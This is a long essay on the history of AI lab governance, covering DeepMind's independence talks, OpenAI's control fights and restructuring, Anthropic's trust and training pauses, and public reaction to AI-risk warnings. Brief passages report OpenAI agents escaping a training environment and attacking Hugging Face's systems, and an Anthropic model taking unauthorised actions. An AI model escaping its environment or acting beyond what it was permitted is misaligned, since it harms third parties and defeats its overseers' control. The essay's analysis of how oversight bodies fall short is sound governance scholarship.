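After the oversight board's only known meeting, at SpaceX in 2015, Hassabis sought firmer independence for DeepMind. Google was reorganising that year under a holding company, Alphabet, which would run some of Google's businesses as separate subsidiaries. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of these subsidiaries.

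Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, published in March 2026, describes a plan for a board of nine: three DeepMind insiders, three people from Alphabet and three independent members. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either would have needed at least two of the independent members for a majority. That would have been real outside oversight, which the 2014 board never provided. In 2016 the plan got as far as a term sheet, an outline of a deal's main conditions.

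Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. Other Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, thought AI was too important to the company's strategy to let go. They also noted that Alphabet's self-driving car business could expect to sell to the public, while DeepMind's only customer was Google. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other DeepMind leaders still said they planned to break away.

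DeepMind's founders had a fallback plan that called for $5 billion of outside money. Reid Hoffman, who had also helped to fund OpenAI, pledged $1 billion of it. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work, guessed that DeepMind was spending about half a billion dollars a year, not counting computing. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted ten years. But DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on its operations between 2020 and 2024, when all of its revenue came from other parts of Google. At that rate, about $1.9 billion a year, $5 billion would have lasted less than three years.

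The talks ended in 2021 without a deal. The founders had the most bargaining power in January 2014, when Facebook was also bidding for the company. After selling it, they could ask for independence but had little to offer in return, and Google had more reason to refuse as AI became more valuable.

Google later took more control of DeepMind. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This gave Hassabis more influence inside Google but ended any prospect of a separate DeepMind. In February 2025, Google dropped a public promise not to develop AI for weapons, a use that DeepMind's founders had tried to rule out when they sold the company.

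In August 2026, a month after calling for an outside watchdog, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reports that he became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Pichai. Hassabis told colleagues that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to think about the big picture. Pichai told them, "We have to accelerate all this work".

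Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left at the same time to start a company with several colleagues. He said the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Hassabis had given much the same reason for wanting to leave. Google has invested in Dean's company and supplies its computing.

Hodson described a contract that would put AGI under an Ethics Board. That contract may soon matter if Hassabis is right that AGI is close. But Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly a member of the board, left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft.

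### Promises between rivals

Several laboratories also made promises about how they would treat one another. In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up principles for AI. FLI kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One, headed "Race Avoidance", says that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Sutskever signed the principles.

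The principle was easy to sign because it named no standard and did not say who would decide whether a team had cut corners. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested this might apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

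Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive offered Hassabis a similar arrangement that would bind both sides. If either laboratory got close to AGI, it would tell the other, and the two would work together so that neither had to neglect safety. Hassabis declined, although he had endorsed this kind of cooperation at Asilomar two years earlier. He may have seen little reason to share control with the laboratory that had ended his hope of avoiding a race.

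OpenAI's promise is hard to test because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. Each laboratory's founders tend to believe they are the careful ones. By late 2026 several companies thought AGI was near, and all of them were still competing.

The Partnership on AI had the broadest membership of any of these efforts. Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017, and the board came to include as many outsiders as company representatives. The Partnership started a public database of harm caused by AI and, in 2023, published guidance on releasing large models. But it could not compel its corporate members to change their behavior, and Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had found no sign that the Partnership was influencing them.

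Some of the Partnership's members also saw it as a competitive move. In January 2018 Brockman suggested the Partnership's head as a possible OpenAI director who would bring "outside credibility". He added that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

### The fight for control of OpenAI

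OpenAI's founders agreed in 2015 that nobody should control AGI alone. Within two years they needed far more money and had to decide who would control the company that raised it.

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that it had become possible to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, so a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power to compete. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought building AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion in hardware. That July Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at first but might no longer be, a view Brockman and Sutskever shared.

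They then argued over a new for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and proposed that he "unequivocally have initial control", which he said would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. As others joined, the board would grow to perhaps 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. He added that boards of sensible people almost never had a real fight decided by a single vote.

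Sutskever and Brockman doubted the plan would work out that way. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motive.

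They criticised themselves almost as harshly, writing that the prospect of making money within two or three years had led them to neglect the question of control. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had said it was free from the need for financial return. Musk replied nine minutes later that their message was "the final straw". He told the others to leave or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

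OpenAI was still short of money. Its founders considered selling a new digital currency, but its safety staff had many concerns and Musk refused to support the idea. He wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for the research by selling self-driving cars, and Musk agreed. Brockman argued instead for trying to stay a non-profit and putting more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Musk left the board that February. By late March Altman was working on a plan to offer investors a return of up to 50 times their money.

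### The for-profit arm

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. The original non-profit had raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, non-profits and former OpenAI staff. That was about an eighth of the $1 billion announced in 2015. Musk, who had promised to cover whatever the other donors did not, gave $38 million.

OpenAI tried to raise capital without handing control to investors. The non-profit's board would govern the subsidiary, and investors had to agree that the charter came first even if they lost everything. OpenAI capped their profits, at 100 times the investment for the first group. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the non-profit would get anything above that. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and only those without one could vote where investors'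 interests might conflict with the mission. The non-profit kept the right to govern any AGI.

In 2020 Altman explained the cap by saying that a successful AGI company might capture "all future value in the universe" and that no single group of investors should have it. In May 2023 he told Congress that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

These rules were much stronger than the release rule of 2015. Most directors had no shares to protect, and they could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Altman six months after his testimony.

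### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to remove him. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had become OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

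Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety. But directors who oversee safety depend on the chief executive for information, and they can hardly do the job if they cannot replace one they believe is misleading them.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They lost because the company's staff and computing could go elsewhere. Altman's 2015 plan to pay researchers in other start-ups' shares might have prevented part of this problem. By 2023 many employees held shares in OpenAI itself and were waiting for a sale that would let them cash in some of them. Some surely supported Altman for other reasons, including the board's poor explanation of its decision, but the shares and the pending sale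 gave employees a strong reason to want him back.

### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control. A public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, would run the business, while the non-profit would do charitable work in fields such as health and education. Not For Private Gain, an open letter published in April 2025, objected that no sum of money could advance the non-profit's mission as much as control of a leading AI company.

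OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After more than a year of review, the two officials accepted a compromise in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), those directors must consider "only the Mission" on safety and security matters.

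The following comparison draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Safeguard | From 2019 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Non-profit controls the business | Yes, including management | No | It appoints directors and can halt a release |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
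| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not by default | Yes, in the charter |
| Non-profit receives profits above a cap | Yes | No | No, but it holds 26 per cent of the company |

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model even when it meets the company's own risk standards. This is close to the "second key" that Altman proposed in 2015, with two differences. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, whereas Altman and Musk were to hold the first two keys themselves. Two public officials can also take the non-profit's directors to court if they neglect their duty, so OpenAI's strongest remaining safeguard exists partly because of outside legal pressure.

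Critics doubted that the committee would use its power. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board had tried to impose its judgement, but it failed, so the example does little to support OpenAI's case. Not For Private Gain called the outcome much better than the first proposal but raised concerns about divided loyalties. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter would also sit on the company's board at first. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to favour speed.

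In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave a second seat of this kind to Paul Christiano, who also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* called his appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. But Christiano had led the work on learning from human preferences, and few people were better qualified to judge what OpenAI told the committee.

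The appointment came weeks after OpenAI agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which dealt with severe risks, shortly before. The incident exposed a weakness that the committee shares with the 2015 release rule. The committee may review how OpenAI develops its models, but its clearest power is to stop a release, and these agents did their damage without being released. Even for releases, Altman or someone he chooses makes the first decision, according to Stokel-Walker.

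### A trial about a deadline

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that the company had betrayed its mission. He asked for the two men's removal and more than $150 billion, which he said would go to the non-profit. In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard 11 days of testimony and argument. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims.

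The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI argued that it had never promised to stay a non-profit for ever and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his leadership. The 2017 emails support the second point. They also show that he later told his co-founders to keep OpenAI a non-profit or leave, and that they chose to keep it a non-profit. The co-founders created the for-profit arm about 18 months later.

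Altman told the jury that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. A stake that large, even if legal, creates the conflict of interest the founders had set out to avoid.

The verdict also showed how little a donor can do to enforce a charity's promises. Musk lost because he sued too late, while the attorneys general had already obtained many of the conditions they wanted without a trial.

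### Anthropic's restraint

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to put more emphasis on safety. They also designed a structure to protect their mission. A trust, meant to have five members with no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and after the company's stock market launch in November 2026 the founders held 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

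Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down more than once. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that summer, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause.

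On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do research on making AI more capable.

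The delay is good evidence that a company can give up some speed for safety, even just after selling shares to the public. But Amodei announced it as the company's own decision, which the company could reverse. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that delaying the training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors had not promised to wait.

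Many people inside the companies have concluded that the companies cannot solve this problem alone. According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to help control the pace of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

### Did fear of Google start a race?

Critics accuse Musk and Altman of causing the race they feared. In 2015 DeepMind was the only major company openly trying to build AGI, according to Not For Private Gain, and OpenAI became its rival. People who distrusted OpenAI's leaders then founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all thought AI was too dangerous to leave to the people already building it.

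Google's behaviour supports the charge. Its researchers published the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Google also developed chatbots but was slow to release them. Competition from ChatGPT clearly made it less cautious. It hurried, and soon had to answer for a factual error in an advertisement for its chatbot and for a model that drew Nazi soldiers as Black.

The founders' defenders can argue that the race would have happened anyway. Companies were paying AI researchers very large sums before OpenAI existed, and Facebook, by Sutskever's estimate, had at least 15,000 graphics processors in 2017. That July, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sutskever and Karpathy both thought that progress depended mainly on computing power, since the basic ideas behind neural networks were decades old. If they were right, anyone with enough money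 could have made similar advances.

This is a good reply to the claim that OpenAI alone caused the race, but it does little to show when the race would have begun without OpenAI. Google had the main technology needed for a chatbot for several years but did not release one widely, partly because a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation and the product might hurt its search business. Another start-up could have used the published Transformer, but it would have needed investors willing to spend heavily on an unproven idea. OpenAI's founders probably brought the race forward, perhaps by a few years, though nobody can measure this.

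OpenAI's founders acted more out of private distrust of Google than in response to anything Hawking or Bostrom had asked for. A person could accept either man's warning without supporting a new laboratory. Scott Alexander, for example, accepted much of Bostrom's argument but attacked OpenAI's original plan. But the public warnings helped make AGI a cause that could attract researchers and rich donors.

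Musk and Altman also achieved part of what they wanted, since no single company controlled the most advanced AI in 2026. As a result, one careful company can now achieve much less by slowing down. If Anthropic had been far ahead of everyone else, its six-week delay might have postponed dangerous capabilities by closer to six weeks.

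## Did the warnings alarm the public or hurt AI research?

ITIF, the think tank behind the Luddite Award, predicted that talk of an AI apocalypse would scare the public and politicians into withdrawing their support for the field. People who welcomed the warnings thought that famous people had drawn attention to a neglected problem. ITIF's prediction depended on newspapers spreading alarm, readers becoming alarmed, and funders then spending less.

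### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Journalists made the subject dramatic. Ingham and Mollard began their AFP report on Hawking's BBC interview with the psychotic computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the robot assassin in *The Terminator*. Hawking and his colleagues had encouraged this a little. According to a University of Nottingham blog post on British press coverage, the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, inspired their article for The Independent.

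*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how overall coverage of AI in The New York Times changed from 1986 to the middle of 2016. Ethan Fast was at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz was the Microsoft researcher who had chaired the AAAI panel. They searched more than three million articles and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

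Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Both kinds became much more common after 2009, in similar proportion. But the share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. The newspaper was also publishing many more articles about AI, so its readers came across this fear far more often than that increase suggests. Worry about jobs rose sharply too, and "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015.

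The figure for loss of control is fairly rough. The workers found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes removed all these errors but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. Wrongly marked paragraphs would inflate the count in every period, so they probably do not explain the rise. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise fear of loss of control in Reddit posts, and found a similar increase there between 2010 and 2015.

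The growth in coverage began five years before Hawking and Musk spoke, so they cannot have started it. The growth followed advances in deep learning and a front-page story about Horvitz's panel at Asilomar. The panelists had been mostly sceptical, but the newspaper reported that scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress were debating whether to limit research. AI researchers could therefore set off alarming coverage without celebrities, even when they meant to reassure people.

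### Experts in something else

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019) arranged celebrities' public statements about AI as an existential threat from 2014 to 2018 in chronological order, together with policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The celebrities were undoubted experts in other fields, but Galanos considered their knowledge of AI questionable. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) defines "expanding experts" as scientists who use the prestige they have earned in one field to speak for another. Sociologists had mostly studied how experts deal with lay people, rather than how experts move into other fields.

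Galanos concluded that the statements had influenced government documents and that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The influence is easy to see in what British MPs and White House officials discussed but much harder to see in their decisions, since both groups mostly set superintelligence aside. The fact that a statement came before a document doesn't show that the document would have been different without it.

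The claim that experts were absent is too strong. Stuart Russell co-signed the first warning, and AI researchers spoke at the White House workshops and in the Senate. Even Ingham and Mollard, who opened with killer robots, quoted four specialists in AI or computer science, all of whom thought Hawking was exaggerating or that true AI was far off. One of them, Tony Cohn of Leeds University, said it would not arrive in his lifetime. Readers who saw only the headlines would not have known that newspapers had consulted specialists.

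### What the polls found

Pollsters asked about the danger several times in these years. Many people agreed that AI was a threat when the question suggested it, but few ranked it among the most likely causes of human extinction. In March 2016, Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) reported a YouGov survey for the British Science Association in which 36 per cent said that the rise of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. When YouGov asked Britons the same year to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5 per cent chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023).

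Most Americans did not share Hawking's fear either. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports a poll on his prediction that AI could end humanity. Twenty-seven per cent thought it probably would, rising to 38 per cent among people under 30, and 50 per cent of all respondents thought it probably would not. In a 60 Minutes and Vanity Fair poll published by CBS News, 30 per cent of Americans considered artificial intelligence a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, while about two thirds thought the opposite.

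None of these polls has a matching one from just before the warnings, so they cannot show whether opinion changed in 2014. The closest baseline is a 1987 question about whether AI would do society more harm or more good, which Monmouth University repeated in April 2015. In 1987, 20 per cent of Americans expected more good, 39 per cent more harm, and 29 per cent equal amounts of both. By 2015 only 11 per cent expected more good. Americans had become less hopeful about AI, but the warnings covered only the last of the 28 years between the two polls.

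When Monmouth University (2023) asked again, 9 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm, 41 per cent expected more harm and 46 per cent expected equal amounts, almost the same as in 2015. The share expecting more harm had risen by only two points since 1987, and most of the growth was in the "equal amounts" answer. But fear of extinction had increased. In 2015, 44 per cent were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence, and 55 per cent were not. In 2023, 55 per cent of the 805 adults surveyed were worried.

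The British figures also suggest that opinion changed in 2023. After six years of tracking, the share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten points. YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT and to a new statement, signed by senior AI researchers, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The effects of the two cannot be separated, but the earlier warnings came without a product that people could try, and the figure stayed low for years afterwards.

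By 2026 many people were uneasy about AI, mostly for reasons closer to Andrew Ng's concern about jobs than to Hawking's about human extinction. In a King's College London survey of over 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the British public, seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of losing jobs to AI, and more than half expected widespread unemployment (Desmarais, 2026). Of the 2,000 members of the public asked about AI in general, 41 per cent were afraid of it, 48 per cent would rather avoid it, and 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. Americans had similar worries, although Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that workers who expected AI to destroy jobs did not expect to lose their own.

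These questions differ too much from those of 2015 and 2016 to measure the change exactly, but the answers show that fear does not always keep people away from a technology. In the King's survey, 43 per cent agreed that they would use AI in the future and 26 per cent disagreed.

### Where the money went

Investment in AI grew after the warnings. Galanos quotes estimates by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, that venture capitalists put $4 billion to $5 billion into AI in 2016, and private equity firms another $1 billion to $3 billion. This was more than three times the amount in 2013, the year before the warnings. Large technology companies such as Google and Baidu spent $20 billion to $30 billion, including acquisitions.

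Researchers in Britain noticed the same change. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists there between 2017 and 2020. One said he had struggled in 2007 and 2008 to sell the idea of an AI-run investment fund to some of Europe's richest families. Ten years later, he said, almost anyone with AI in a business plan could get money "at the drop of a hat", though he admitted he was exaggerating slightly. A specialist in construction engineering complained that reviewers would now reject a proposal for traditional machine learning because it was not called AI. A researcher on conversational systems was pleased that the excitement had brought her department so many students.

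Many of these specialists were bothered by people's high hopes for AI. One described a colleague in psychology who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. Engineers had told him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices, but the reviewers would not approve his project unless he promised it. Another interviewee feared that industries were "almost betting" on AI to solve their problems and would turn against it when it failed. According to Conn, Ng and LeCun had both raised the prospect of another AI winter at the December 2015 symposium, but they expected it to come from technical obstacles that researchers could not overcome.

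The history of the field supports them. In the New York Times articles, complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, at the start of an earlier AI winter, and coverage then shrank until 1995. Galanos also cites Arie Rip, who studied expectations about nanotechnology and coined "nanophobia-phobia" for experts' fear that the public has a phobia of their work. ITIF seems to have feared a similar public phobia of AI.

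The investment figures show that funding did not collapse, but the warnings may still have had an effect. Investment tripled, and without the warnings it might have quadrupled. Deep learning was producing impressive results in the same years and would have attracted money regardless of the warnings. Measuring their effect would require a reliable forecast of investment without them, and nobody had one. Predictions that McKinsey collected for the size of the AI market in 2025 ranged from $644 million to $126 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference. Total investment could also have risen while some areas of research lost funding.

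The warnings may even have increased investment. Galanos cites marketing research which found that bad publicity can raise sales of little-known products by making people aware of them. An investor who heard that AI might become powerful enough to end civilisation could reasonably decide to invest in it. The clearest example is OpenAI, founded partly out of fear of Google. The warnings also brought money to research on the risks. Besides the 2015 grants, Conn mentions $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

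### Did fame help?

A famous outsider had damaged AI research before. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers promised, and funding suffered. A veteran whom Galanos interviewed thought people exaggerated Lighthill's influence. The veteran also blamed failed forecasts in grant applications and rivalry between AI researchers, who readily criticised one another's work.

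The body that funded the research commissioned Lighthill, and he told it that AI did not work, which is a reason to stop paying for it. Hawking, who had no such commission, told the public that AI might one day work too well. Someone who believed him could just as easily want to spend more, either on safety or on building such AI first.

The publicity helped people who had been saying similar things without an audience. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at Lausanne University, told Ingham and Mollard that she was pleased a scientist from the "hard sciences" had spoken out. "I've been saying the same thing for years," she said. Famous names could also lead readers to better evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opens with the media "buzzing" over Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book, then immediately discusses a survey of the most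 cited AI scientists.

Some AI researchers were irritated. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no evidence that technology would develop separately from humans. Mathieu Lafourcade of the University of Montpellier found it "a little apocalyptic" and pointed out that a chess program can beat people without being more intelligent than they are. Ganascia's complaint about evidence was fair, but it applied equally to Russell, who knew the field as well as anyone, and to forecasters who expected no danger, because nobody has data about machines that do not exist.

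Conn gives the most favourable account of the effect on researchers. She writes that few were worried about safety at the start of 2015, and that by December most accepted that it was better to consider it sooner than later, though many were still not worried. Shane Legg of DeepMind told the symposium on the social effects of machine learning that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". But Conn was writing for FLI, which had organised much of the year's activity, and the symposium was likely to attract people who already cared about those effects. The speakers also agreed that AI would advance step by step, not in the single dramatic event that many newspapers implied, and they put some effort into distancing themselves from the headlines.

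The organisers of the January letter may have anticipated this problem when they kept the press away from the Puerto Rico meeting and worded the letter mildly. They needed to be careful partly because fame alone was not enough to persuade the field.

The fame of the people giving the warnings probably did more to get the attention of politicians and donors than to change researchers' minds. Musk's influence is especially hard to judge because he was also paying for the research, and a computer scientist who thought his talk of demons was foolish could still apply for one of his grants.
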